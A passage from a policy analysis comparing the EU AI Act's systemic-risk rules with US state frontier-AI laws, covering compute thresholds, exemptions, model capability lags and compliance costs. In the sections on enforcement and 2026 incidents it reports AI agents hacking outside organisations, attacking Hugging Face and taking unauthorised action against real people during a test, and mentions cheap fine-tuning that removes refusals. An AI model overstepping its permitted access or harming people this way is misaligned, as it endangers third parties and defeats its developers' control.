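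The criteria are in the Act's Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. The first ones cover the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, input and output types, test results, autonomy, and the tools it can use. The other two concern reach. The Commission presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also considers the number of registered end users. The list doesn't include the developer's revenue or staff numbers.

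A popular model from a small company is therefore an obvious candidate for designation. If a startup's model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 12,000 European businesses have signed up for it, the model meets the presumption about reach, but the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and decide.

A dangerous model with few users is harder to designate, because the Act compares its capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Suppose that in 2028 a small developer produces a model as capable as the best models of 2026, including in any abilities that worried governments at the time. The Commission would struggle to call its capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models in 2028. It could try to rely on the model's impact instead, but that would be easier to show after some harm had occurred. Designation works best for small developers that have caught up with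 the leaders or have very many customers.

The Commission's designation power is also limited to general-purpose models. Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output, but a model that can only design proteins isn't general-purpose, so the Commission can't designate it under these rules, no matter what it can design.

A developer above 10^25 FLOP owes the stricter duties as soon as it meets that condition, while a developer designated by the Commission owes them only once it learns of the decision. If the designated developer has already published the weights, other people may have been copying and altering the model for months by then. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

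Read literally, Article 51 places any model with high-impact capabilities in the tier, whatever its training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the leading models would then be in the tier without a designation. But the Act leaves it to the Commission to specify the tests for these capabilities, and until it does, the guidelines treat compute as the only general trigger for notification. Few developers are likely to notify the Commission voluntarily when the definition of high-impact capabilities has no numerical threshold.

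### What small firms get instead of a revenue test

The Act treats small companies more leniently but doesn't exempt them from the systemic-risk tier. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that regulators take proportionality into account when they fine small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up. The Commission also promised "particular consideration" in enforcement to companies that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025.

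The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every developer with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling. Under the American laws, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no fine for breaking the main duties. A startup that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing could owe up to €15 million in Europe. That is under 1% of what it raised, so the threat of losing access to the European market may well matter more to it.

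### What the open-source exemption lifts

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a "free and open-source licence" doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative either. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it or whether the developer respected copyright.

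Posting the weights online isn't enough to qualify. The developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and its use, including its abilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
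- a requirement for extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

An open-weight model can be free for almost everyone and still fail the EU's open-source test if its licence has a clause about user numbers, as Meta's Llama licences do. The developer may require credit, require people who share modified versions to use similar terms, or forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the safety restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

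The developer can't charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this strictly. A model doesn't qualify if people can reach it only through the developer's own website and must pay or view ads there. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally counts as payment too, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Selling optional support or a premium version is allowed as long as the free version stays usable, and dealings between very small companies (microenterprises) don't count as payment.

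The open-source exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk tier. The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that open-source models help research and growth, and that publishing a model's inner workings already achieves much of what the documentation is for. Publishing weights makes a model more transparent, but it doesn't test the model for dangerous abilities or make it safer, so it can't replace the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP. It also makes some of those duties harder to perform, since a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

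The open-source exemption therefore creates no gap in the tier itself, but it affects safety indirectly. Open-source developers need not have ready the documentation that includes a model's test results and the computing used to train it, which the AI Office would want to see when deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold. But the Office can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission, which it can't do with a closed one. If the Office has enough staff, that access is probably worth more than the missing documentation.

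### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

The Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops the model and places it on the market. The Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

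Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, makes a useful example:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

An AI company that trained the model further with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would far exceed the guide figure and become the provider of a systemic-risk model. It would have to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties for its version. Under the American laws, if they are read in the way that protects ordinary businesses, no one would have any duties for the same model. A supermarket that fine-tuned a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with 10^21 FLOP of its own would use 100,000 times less compute than the European guide figure, so the EU rules protect it more clearly than the American laws do.

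If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute it took to train the original model, the guide figure is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. Below that tier, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

The one-third guide leaves a gap just below the tier. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the original developer never passed it, and the second company used less than a third of the original's compute, so neither clearly owes the stricter duties. This narrow gap exists only when the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could still argue that the modification was significant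 in some other way.

More seriously, computing is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests takes very little computing. The European Commission justifies its numerical guide by the amount of data a modification normally involves, which makes sense for changes in general ability. For the removal of safeguards, the underlying test of whether systemic risk has changed significantly is more useful, but the Commission would have to set aside its guide to apply that test.

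### How things stood in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes technical discussions with developers as the Office's first choice.

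The AI Office has nonetheless begun to use its formal powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers in the systemic-risk tier. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points to doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act regulates models on the market, and the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. This weakness would remain even if the compute threshold were zero.

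The Act also obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. No list seems to be public yet, and the Commission doesn't seem to have publicly designated a model or accepted a rebuttal. The power to designate is therefore untested, and the AI Office may not have enough staff to use it often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team that must watch the leading laboratories has little time to search for promising models from little-known companies. Complaints, whistleblowers and alerts from the Scientific Panel, which first met only this summer, may reveal more of them.

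The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of 27 July 2026. The AI Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the Act. California's technology department, by contrast, can only make recommendations to the legislature. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to relieve local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

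LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order would be unfortunate for the coverage of small developers. If the review raised the threshold, more of them would fall outside the tier, and the Commission would then rely more on designation, whose criteria it had postponed.

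The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a July 2026 law that simplified parts of the Act, kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the open-source exemption. Its main delay was to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on what a system is used for, such as hiring or policing. Those rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The omnibus also extended the Act's measures for smaller companies to small mid-caps, a change that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks in its first article. The European Commission had estimated that this would help another 8,250 companies, but very few of them are likely to train models with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP.

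### One small developer under both sets of rules

Each row of the table describes a company with $50 million in annual revenue that does business in both the EU and California. The rows differ only in how much computing the company's model took and whether the company releases the model.

| The company's model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, released | Basic duties; the stricter ones only if the Commission designates the model | No duties, and no official can add any |
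| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, released | Stricter duties unless a rebuttal succeeds; fines of up to €15 million | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, released | Stricter duties unless a rebuttal succeeds; fines of up to €15 million | Short report, incident reports, no false statements, whistleblower protection; no fines for the company |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used only for in-house research | Doubtful whether any duties apply | As above, but without the report |

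The EU's gap for this company covers its smaller models, and the Commission can close it one model at a time if it knows which models to look for. California's gap applies however much computing the company uses, as long as its revenue stays at or below $500 million. In-house research is the only case where California requires more of the company than the EU clearly does.

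## How capable are the models that fall below the thresholds?

A company with modest revenue and training runs too small for the American laws to cover can now build a model about as good as the best models from four to eight months earlier. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese developers of open-weight models. The sharpest jumps in dangerous abilities, such as attacking a computer network without human help, have still come first from the largest American companies, which the state laws and the EU tier cover.

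The Chinese companies matter here because they show what American startups might also be able to do. If Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, can get a result with a given amount of computing, a San Francisco startup with the same budget could try to do the same, and the state laws would place no duties on it. California and the European Union have little power over a laboratory in Beijing, with or without a threshold.

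### Counting the models above each line

Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, comes from a simulation. Epoch projected the largest training run of each year from trends in spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of runs. It assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010, with some adjustment for the number of models that use more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. It then estimated how many notable models developers would publish each year, sampled models from this distribution, and counted how many exceeded each compute threshold.

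The central case extends past trends, so the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030. In the conservative case, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, which gives about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive case gives 80 and 528, so the estimates for the start of 2027 differ eightfold, even though that date is less than two years after the forecast.

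The counts also omit some models, because Epoch AI includes only publicly known models that meet its notability criteria. It also counts a model and the later versions built on it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. The omissions matter less at 10^26 FLOP, since models that large rarely go unnoticed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a second forecast, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It uses the same Epoch AI data, so it isn't independent support.

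With the start of 2027 weeks away, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast was right. There may be ten models above the American threshold by now, or forty. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of model scores gives no compute figure for the closed flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released that year. The largest run with a public estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, which broke the trend toward larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes part of the change to heavy spending on experiments to find better training methods.

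### Which companies are on which side

All of these classifications rest on estimates. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. Its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true number could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24, below the European threshold, to 2 × 10^27, far above the American one. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, but an older estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, is slightly lower than the one for GPT-5.

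The leading American developers all have revenue far above the $500 million threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure alone at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose sales count toward its total. Some Chinese developers are below the threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, at $105 million. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from roughly $200 million in April 2026 to around $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV cites.

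| Company | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties under the state laws | EU systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | All | In |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | All | In |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Almost certainly all, because of other models | In |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear; no estimate for its 2026 model | In |
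| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | None on this estimate | In |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10^24 | Not known | None | Just below the line |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 | No | None | Out on this model |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10^24 | No | None | Out on this model |

The compute estimate for DeepSeek's model is 3% below the European line but could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the model's classification in the last column is about as likely to be wrong as right. An older Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, would be in the tier if Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 is right, but Epoch inferred that figure from test scores. The comparison with the American threshold is much more certain, because the Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai models in the table stay under 10^26 even at the top of their estimated ranges.

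Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, probably falls between the two lines. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but analysts think it uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, and only those enter the European Commission's rule of thumb for training compute:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

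K3 would pass the European threshold after 16 trillion tokens of training and the American one after 160 trillion. Sixteen trillion is an ordinary amount for a leading model today, but 160 trillion is more than four times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example of a heavily trained model. Reinforcement learning after the main run could add to the total, but it would have to add a great deal to reach the American threshold.

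No company with a public estimate falls clearly into the partly covered class, and every company known to exceed the compute threshold is rich. The class may include a few well-funded startups that publish neither their compute nor their revenue, but for now most exempt developers are exempt because they fall below the compute threshold.

Thinking Machines, an American startup, is the sort of company the exemption is meant for. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters (Tunguz, 2026), which was developed with some help from Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune (2026). Public sources don't establish Inkling's training compute or the company's revenue. Another American company, Cursor, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. If the state laws count only a company's own computing, Cursor probably has no duties for that agent.

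### Why a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Epoch AI's usual estimate for language models is about a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes far less two years later:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At the midpoint prices for chip rental, the cost of achieving the same result falls from about $250 million to $28 million, even if chips get no cheaper. About a month later, that result also falls below the European threshold.

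The 10^26 figure is a little over three years old. A model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 3 × 10^24 now, which is below every threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* assumes slower progress, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, a rate that matches older measurements on image recognition. At that rate the same model would need about 2 × 10^25 now, which is above the EU tier's threshold but still below the American ones.

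Both rates come from models that are several years old, and progress looks faster in recent pairs of models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with an estimated 6.8 times less compute. If the compute needed for a given score fell threefold a year, it would have fallen only about 2.2 times in those eight and a half months. The uncertainty in the GPT-5 compute estimate is easily large enough to explain the difference, so this pair can't establish a new rate.

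The widest contrast is between Grok 4, which scored 147.1 in July 2025 after the largest known training run, and Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.4 less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Transformer notes that testers hadn't found Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models of its own time either, and that some observers suspect xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. A law based on compute therefore puts its heaviest duties on xAI, which trained less efficiently, and none on Kimi K2.5's developer.

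A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year, because training budgets grow even faster than efficiency. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes how fixed thresholds require risk frameworks from companies whose models are far from dangerous, while exempting capable models from efficient developers. The EU can correct both errors by letting developers rebut their classification and by designating models below the threshold, but American states would need to pass new laws.

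Small developers also have places to buy computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." That shortage pushed the company toward fundamental research and efficiency, according to Fortune.

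### Computing that the training total misses

The laws also count compute used after the main training run, including for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company can therefore cross a threshold long after the main run ends. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because estimates based on a model's size and training data cover only the main run.

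None of the laws counts the computing used when people run a model. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent may work on one task for hours. Both tend to do better with more computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that all of them ignore this kind of computing. In its hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can try repeatedly and think for longer.

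Computing at run time also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate training compute. Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because part of their performance came from extra reasoning at run time.

The computing used to run a model would be hard to count toward a threshold, because users do most of it after the developer has finished. It is also cheap. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested models against a simulated corporate network with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By Epoch AI's measure, capacity for this kind of long-running work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power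 grew 2.6-fold.

More generally, developers can gain capability with little new training compute of their own.

### How far behind the smaller developers are

No published study seems to measure the lag between large and small developers directly. Researchers instead compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute in 2026 because Z.ai and Moonshot, which each earn less than $500 million a year, have made the leading open-weight models. It is imperfect because OpenAI and Alibaba also publish weights.

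The usual method is to take a new open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between the two releases. The answer depends on the test:

- Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does the same with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.
- CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them used material that the developer could not have trained on.
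- UK AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks. The main one, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Date | Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | General | About 3 months |
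| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders since January | General | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Mid-2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
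| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6–7 months |

The apparent disagreement between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four comes more from CAISI's choice of model than from the material it kept private. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which wasn't the best open-weight model that month. On Epoch AI's own index, V4-Pro scores level with GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

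The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI, which found the model's general ability comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI found its hacking ability comparable to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and UK AISI found the same on its short hacking tasks.

UK AISI previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. On Epoch AI's general measure, the gap grew slightly, from three months to four. Neither change is large enough to support a forecast.

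The lag tends to be longer on longer tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier on UK AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated network it fell short of a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

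A lag stated in months can also lead regulators to underestimate the capability gap when progress is fast. Epoch AI describes its four-month lag as a gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Still, the exempt companies are close to the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all have systems that meet this definition, though available estimates suggest that none of the three is a frontier developer under the state laws. In July 2026, a ranking in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put Moonshot third in the world for peak model performance, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

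These models also spread far beyond their developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. By then, users can run models of that capability without a data centre or an account with a provider.

### What still comes first from the largest companies

The best evidence for the exemptions is the record of which developers reach dangerous abilities first. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Both companies are far above every threshold. UK AISI's lag figures measure how quickly open-weight models caught up with earlier abilities, and UK AISI warns that the figures don't predict how quickly anyone will match the new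 jumps.

Three months later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 did so on none. In the second test, the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

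K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best American models. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-run network.

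The institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't switch them off. K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the assessment came out. So an attacker gains less from using a leading closed model instead of an open-weight one than the scores suggest.

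The gap may have shrunk since. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The task differs from the one that K3 failed, but an uncovered developer's model was producing working attacks on a major browser about six months after the jumps of April.

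Most testing covers hacking because the results are easy to check. Legislators worried at least as much about biological weapons, but there seems to be no comparable public measurement of the lag in that area. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but this doesn't show how much the model knows. UK AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

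The safety of the exemptions therefore depends heavily on what people do before exempt developers catch up. If a covered company must report a dangerous new ability and defenders use the following months to fix their systems, an uncovered company that reaches the same ability later does less harm. This approach suits software flaws, but defenders can do much less in six months about an ability they can't patch against, such as help with a pathogen.

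### Who was involved in the incidents of 2026

The serious incidents of 2026 with a named developer involved large companies. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The Decoder cites the attack as a warning of what such systems do outside a test. A European investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic followed, over agents hacking outside organisations. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests, but its summary does not name the developer.

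The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face helped protect itself with GLM-5.2, a model from a developer the laws don't cover. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

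If models from small developers were already causing widespread harm, surveys might show it. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, American adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also came out around that period. But three months is a short time, and a poll would miss attacks on companies if their customers never heard about them.

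The incident record is weaker evidence for the exemptions than it seems. The largest companies have the most users and run the most agents, so they would have the most incidents even if their models were safer than others'. The law also requires them to report incidents, unlike developers the laws don't cover. When someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer, its developer has no log and may never find out. No public tally sorts incidents by developer size, and one may be slow to appear. From 2027, California will publish summaries of the incident reports it receives, but Reason Foundation notes that the state will anonymise them.

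## Is there a good reason to exempt developers by size?

There is a good reason to exempt developers that train small models, and supporters and critics of the thresholds mostly accept it. Hardly anyone thinks that a university group training a model with 10^24 operations should file the same reports as OpenAI. New York's exemption for universities reflects the same view. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) describes wide agreement between industry and government that the most advanced systems should have their own legal category.

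The dispute is about companies that train very large models before they earn much revenue, and companies that train capable models with little compute. The usual arguments for exempting small developers apply less well to both than to a university.

### What compliance costs

A small company needs about as many hours as a large one to write a safety plan, but it has less money to pay for them. If most compliance costs are fixed in this way, rules burden the smallest developers most.

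In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft of the Act that the European Parliament favoured. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on testing.

| Training compute | Testing by the company | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of the investment in the model |
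|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between the two rows, the investment grows 33-fold but the compliance cost only 1.7-fold, so the cost is proportionally heaviest for small models. The Future Society still called it negligible at 10^24 FLOP, but it charged every model €41 million for a year of staff, a figure taken from OpenAI's 2022 spending, and assumed that developers buy their chips. Both assumptions make small models look expensive. If a startup instead spent €5 million on staff and rented the chips, which costs about $2.5 million for 10^24 FLOP at the midpoint prices, compliance would add about 11% to its budget.

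At 10^26 FLOP the assumptions hardly matter. The rented computing alone costs about $250 million, and compliance adds less than 1%.

American estimates are cruder, but they are also small for a company of that size. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used chatbots to estimate the hours of work that the original RAISE bill would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, a rate that economists advising California have used for lawyers, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. The bill covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, so the first year of compliance would cost less than 0.3% as much as one training run.

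Official estimates aren't much more reliable than a chatbot's. For a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, reports that three industry groups called this a significant underestimate, and that federal auditors have found large errors in both directions in such estimates. Even if the true burden were ten times the official estimate, it would cost each company only about $335,000 a year at the lawyers' rate.

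The cost argument therefore supports a compute threshold much better than it supports adding a revenue test. Every company that the revenue test exempts has paid for or started a training run of 10^26 operations. The cost argument for a revenue test will get stronger as computing gets cheaper, because €1.4 million in compliance costs would be noticeable next to a $25 million run.

Staff time may matter more to a startup than money. A 20-person company that assigned five people to testing for three months would lose a quarter of its workforce for that time. Outside audits demand even more. Brundage and colleagues want more of these audits, but they accept that startups unable to manage even a basic one might give up on launching products.

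In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, which would reduce the trade-off between safety rules and innovation. Frontier developers would be among the first to benefit. Outside evaluation would be harder to automate, because its value comes from being done by someone other than the developer.

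### Competition, staff and votes

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that SB 53 largely writes into law what the major companies already said they were doing. A new duty may cost them almost nothing, while a newcomer has to build the whole process. This is the best argument for a revenue test, because a newcomer has to train a large model before it has anything to sell. But a compliance cost of one or two million dollars is unlikely to stop anyone who can raise $250 million for a training run. The argument would be stronger if the law required a licence or banned the release of risky models, because either could delay a newcomer's first sales by months.

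Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, defend a narrow focus for a different reason. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and they think the chief purpose of regulating now is to learn about new dangers as they appear. Their argument fits what happened in 2026, when the largest jumps in hacking ability came first from companies above every threshold. But uncovered developers followed four to eight months behind on most measures. Watching only the leaders therefore gives everyone else a few months' warning, which helps only if someone acts on it.

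Regulators also have few people who can judge a safety report. The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that frontier models pose real risks but thinks existing government bodies are poorly equipped to evaluate them. Full reports on the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP would make the few that mattered hard to find. That is a reason not to demand full reports from everyone, but a much weaker reason not to ask small developers to report serious incidents, because those reports take up no one's time until something goes wrong.

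The last argument is that a law that applies to only a few rich companies makes fewer political enemies. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, but SB 1047 already spared small companies through its $100 million cost test, and Newsom complained that it ignored small models. The bigger change was in the duties. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 dropped many of the stricter ones, including yearly outside audits. Governor Hochul also objected to the duties in the RAISE Act. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), criticised "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

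Illinois is better evidence for the political argument. Its legislature passed a requirement for yearly independent audits, one of the duties that California had dropped, and applied it only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting the smaller companies may have made it easier to ask more of the large ones.

### Does revenue have anything to do with danger?

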